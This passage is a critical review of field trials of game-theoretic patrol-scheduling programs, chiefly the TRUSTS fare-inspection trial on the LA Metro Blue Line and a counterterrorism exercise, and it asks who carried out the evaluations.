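Fare evasion is far more common than terrorism, so a trial can measure it in weeks. Los Angeles Metro trains carried about 300,000 riders a day and relied on random ticket checks instead of barriers. TRUSTS, the program for scheduling these checks, maximized total revenue from fares and fines. It assumed that regular riders know how likely they are to meet an inspector on their route and buy a ticket only if the expected fine is higher than the fare. The fare was $1.50 and the designers set the fine at $100, so riders in the model pay when the chance of a check is above 1.5%.

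The first version gave officers a fixed list of trains and stations, with a time for each. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports that something interrupted the officers in four of that version's five trials. An officer who stopped to write a citation could miss the next train, which made the rest of the list useless, and officers often abandoned it.

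Even rare delays add up over a shift. If a patrol has 12 checks and each has a 5% chance of a delay, officers will complete the whole list only 54% of the time. In the researchers' simulations with the same 5% chance of delay, officers who gave up after the first interruption brought in 73.5% of the revenue earned under a more flexible plan.

The flexible plan uses a Markov decision process, which models a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The program calculates what officers should do next from any station at any time, with a probability for each option, instead of producing one list. The researchers loaded schedules drawn from this plan onto a phone. After a delay, an officer entered his location, and the app showed a new schedule from there. When the chance of delay rose from 0 to 25%, simulated revenue fell by 3.6% with the flexible plan and by 75% when officers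 gave up.

The designers didn't know how long or how frequent real delays would be, so they created many versions of the model, each with different delays of up to 30 minutes, and found the best plan for each. They tested every plan on the other versions and chose the one whose worst result was best. In every version, delays were unrelated to fare checks. In the field trial, however, officers were delayed because they were writing citations or helping people, so delays were probably more common where there were more evaders.

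### Twenty-one days of fare checks

The field trial ran on the 22-station Blue Line on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day the sheriff's department picked two officers at random for a patrol of up to two hours. On 11 days they followed the program's schedule, and on the other 10 they followed a schedule with each move chosen at random. The researchers didn't tell the officers which kind they had. Officers could ask for a new schedule after a delay, or move somewhere more promising if they thought their current location was a waste of time.

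| Average per 30 minutes | Program | Random schedule plus officers' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Passengers caught without a valid ticket | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Warnings | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Citations | 5.0 | 3.1 |

Officers following the program caught 63% more people than those following random schedules. All the differences in the table are statistically significant. Officers never chose to leave the program's schedule, but they chose to leave the random schedules on eight of the ten days they were used. There were 18 delays under the program and 16 under the random schedules, and they lasted 12 minutes on average.

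This is the best evidence that any of these programs improved real patrols. Almost all the improvement came from checking more people, because the program used ridership data to send officers to busier trains and stations. Officers caught nearly the same share of the passengers they checked, 16.0% under the program and 15.7% under the random schedules, so the results don't show that the program was better at countering fare evaders' attempts to avoid patrols.

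A much simpler plan might therefore have done as well. Delle Fave and colleagues ask whether officers posted permanently at the most crowded places would have caught as many people, but they had no time to test this. They expect riders to learn such a schedule eventually. That risk is the main reason to schedule patrols with a game, and a trial of 21 short patrols couldn't test whether riders would learn. The patrols checked about 4,300 passengers while the line carried about 1.6 million. That is about 0.27% of riders, well below the 1.5% at which the model's riders start to pay.

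The random schedule was also easy to beat. In the earlier simulations, about 80% of riders evaded the fare under it. The researchers chose it partly because they believed most agencies randomize this way when they don't use game theory. They left out the original fixed schedules because the sheriff's department didn't want to risk another failure in the field.

The statistical tests probably overstate how certain the results are. The researchers divided the patrols into half-hour segments and treated them as independent, since officers met different passengers in each. But segments from the same day had the same two officers and many of the same conditions. There were only 21 days, and a footnote implies that the program's schedule came first in each pair of days.

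Catching people was not the program's objective either, because long-run revenue is highest when everyone buys a ticket. A schedule that deterred evasion perfectly would have caught nobody and come last in this trial. Captures bring in some revenue through fines, but less than the model assumed. The real fine was $200, and officers gave two out of three evaders only a warning, so the average fine was about $65. With that average fine, a rider would buy a ticket only if the chance of a check were above 2.3%.

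The objective also left out crime, although the same officers patrolled trains to suppress it. Maximizing revenue gives no reason to send them to a quiet station where passengers are afraid but nearly all have tickets.

Researchers could have measured evasion itself. *Deterrence and fare evasion* (2010) reviews earlier studies that found ticket checks reduced evasion on Vancouver ferries and on public transport in the Netherlands. To detect a fall from 16% to 12%, researchers would need to survey about 1,200 riders under each schedule, or somewhat more because riders on the same train may be alike. The surveyors shouldn't issue fines, or evaders would avoid them too. Both schedules should run over the same period, because other changes also affect evasion. In 2012, for instance, Metro was about to lock the gates at its subway stations, according to *Transit Implements Control Tactics to Combat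 Fare Evasion* (Schlosser, 2012).

### Against human schedulers

The fare trial compared the program with random schedules that officers could change. A separate exercise compared it with schedules made by people. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes this one-day counterterrorism exercise at ten Metro stations, with 80 officers (90 according to Tambe's slides) in 23 teams. The teams patrolled for three hours on schedules made by people and, after a debriefing, for three hours on schedules from the program. Every half hour, observers at each station rated how far they agreed with 12 statements about its security.

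The program's schedules got higher ratings on 11 of the 12 items. The exception was whether the schedule had kept officers from finishing what they were doing, which observers found hard to judge without seeing the schedules. The result is encouraging, but the program's schedules were always tested second, after the teams had practiced for three hours. There was also no attacker, so the ratings measure how secure the stations looked. Appearance could matter for deterrence, but an impressive-looking patrol may still be at the wrong station.

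The researchers also tried a version for ordinary crime that used crime statistics to decide how often officers should visit each station. Over two days, two pairs of officers patrolled 14 stations for two hours a day, writing five citations and making two arrests. The trial did not compare this schedule with any other, so it shows only that officers could follow the plan.

### Who carried out the evaluations

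The developers or the agencies that used the programs produced nearly all of this evidence.

| Evaluation | Who did it | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS and ARMOR simulations | Developers | The payoff that the program maximizes |
| Guns and arrests at LAX | Developers, with police data | Guns found and arrests |
| Boston patrols | Coast Guard, published with the developers | Visits, mock attackers' judgments and reports of illicit activity |
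| Metro trials | Developers and the sheriff's department | People caught, and observers' impressions of security |

The field tests of PAWS, the program for wildlife rangers, also came from its developers and their partners. Both groups had reasons to want success, and they chose what to compare and what to publish. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the developers themselves published several of the weaknesses described here. Outsiders would also have had trouble getting the data.

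Independent reviews have mostly not measured whether the scheduled patrols serve their objective. Tambe states in his slides that IRIS outperformed a human expert over six months, and he cites testimony that GAO gave to Congress in July 2009. In that testimony, GAO discussed an outside evaluation of the air marshals' overall approach to covering flights, which the Homeland Security Institute had published in July 2006, before IRIS existed. GAO found the institute's method reasonable, which supports the marshals' general approach but not IRIS. The marshals began their pilot of IRIS only in October 2009, so a six-month comparison in the testimony would have had to come from earlier tests. Tambe gives no details of the comparison in his slides.

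GAO's 2011 Coast Guard review examined MSRAM, the model that scores the risk to each target, not the patrols that PROTECT scheduled. The Rajasthan trial of police checkpoints measured accidents and deaths, which are much closer to what the police wanted to change than arrests are, but no program chose the schedules. No published study by outsiders appears to have compared real outcomes with and without any of these programs.
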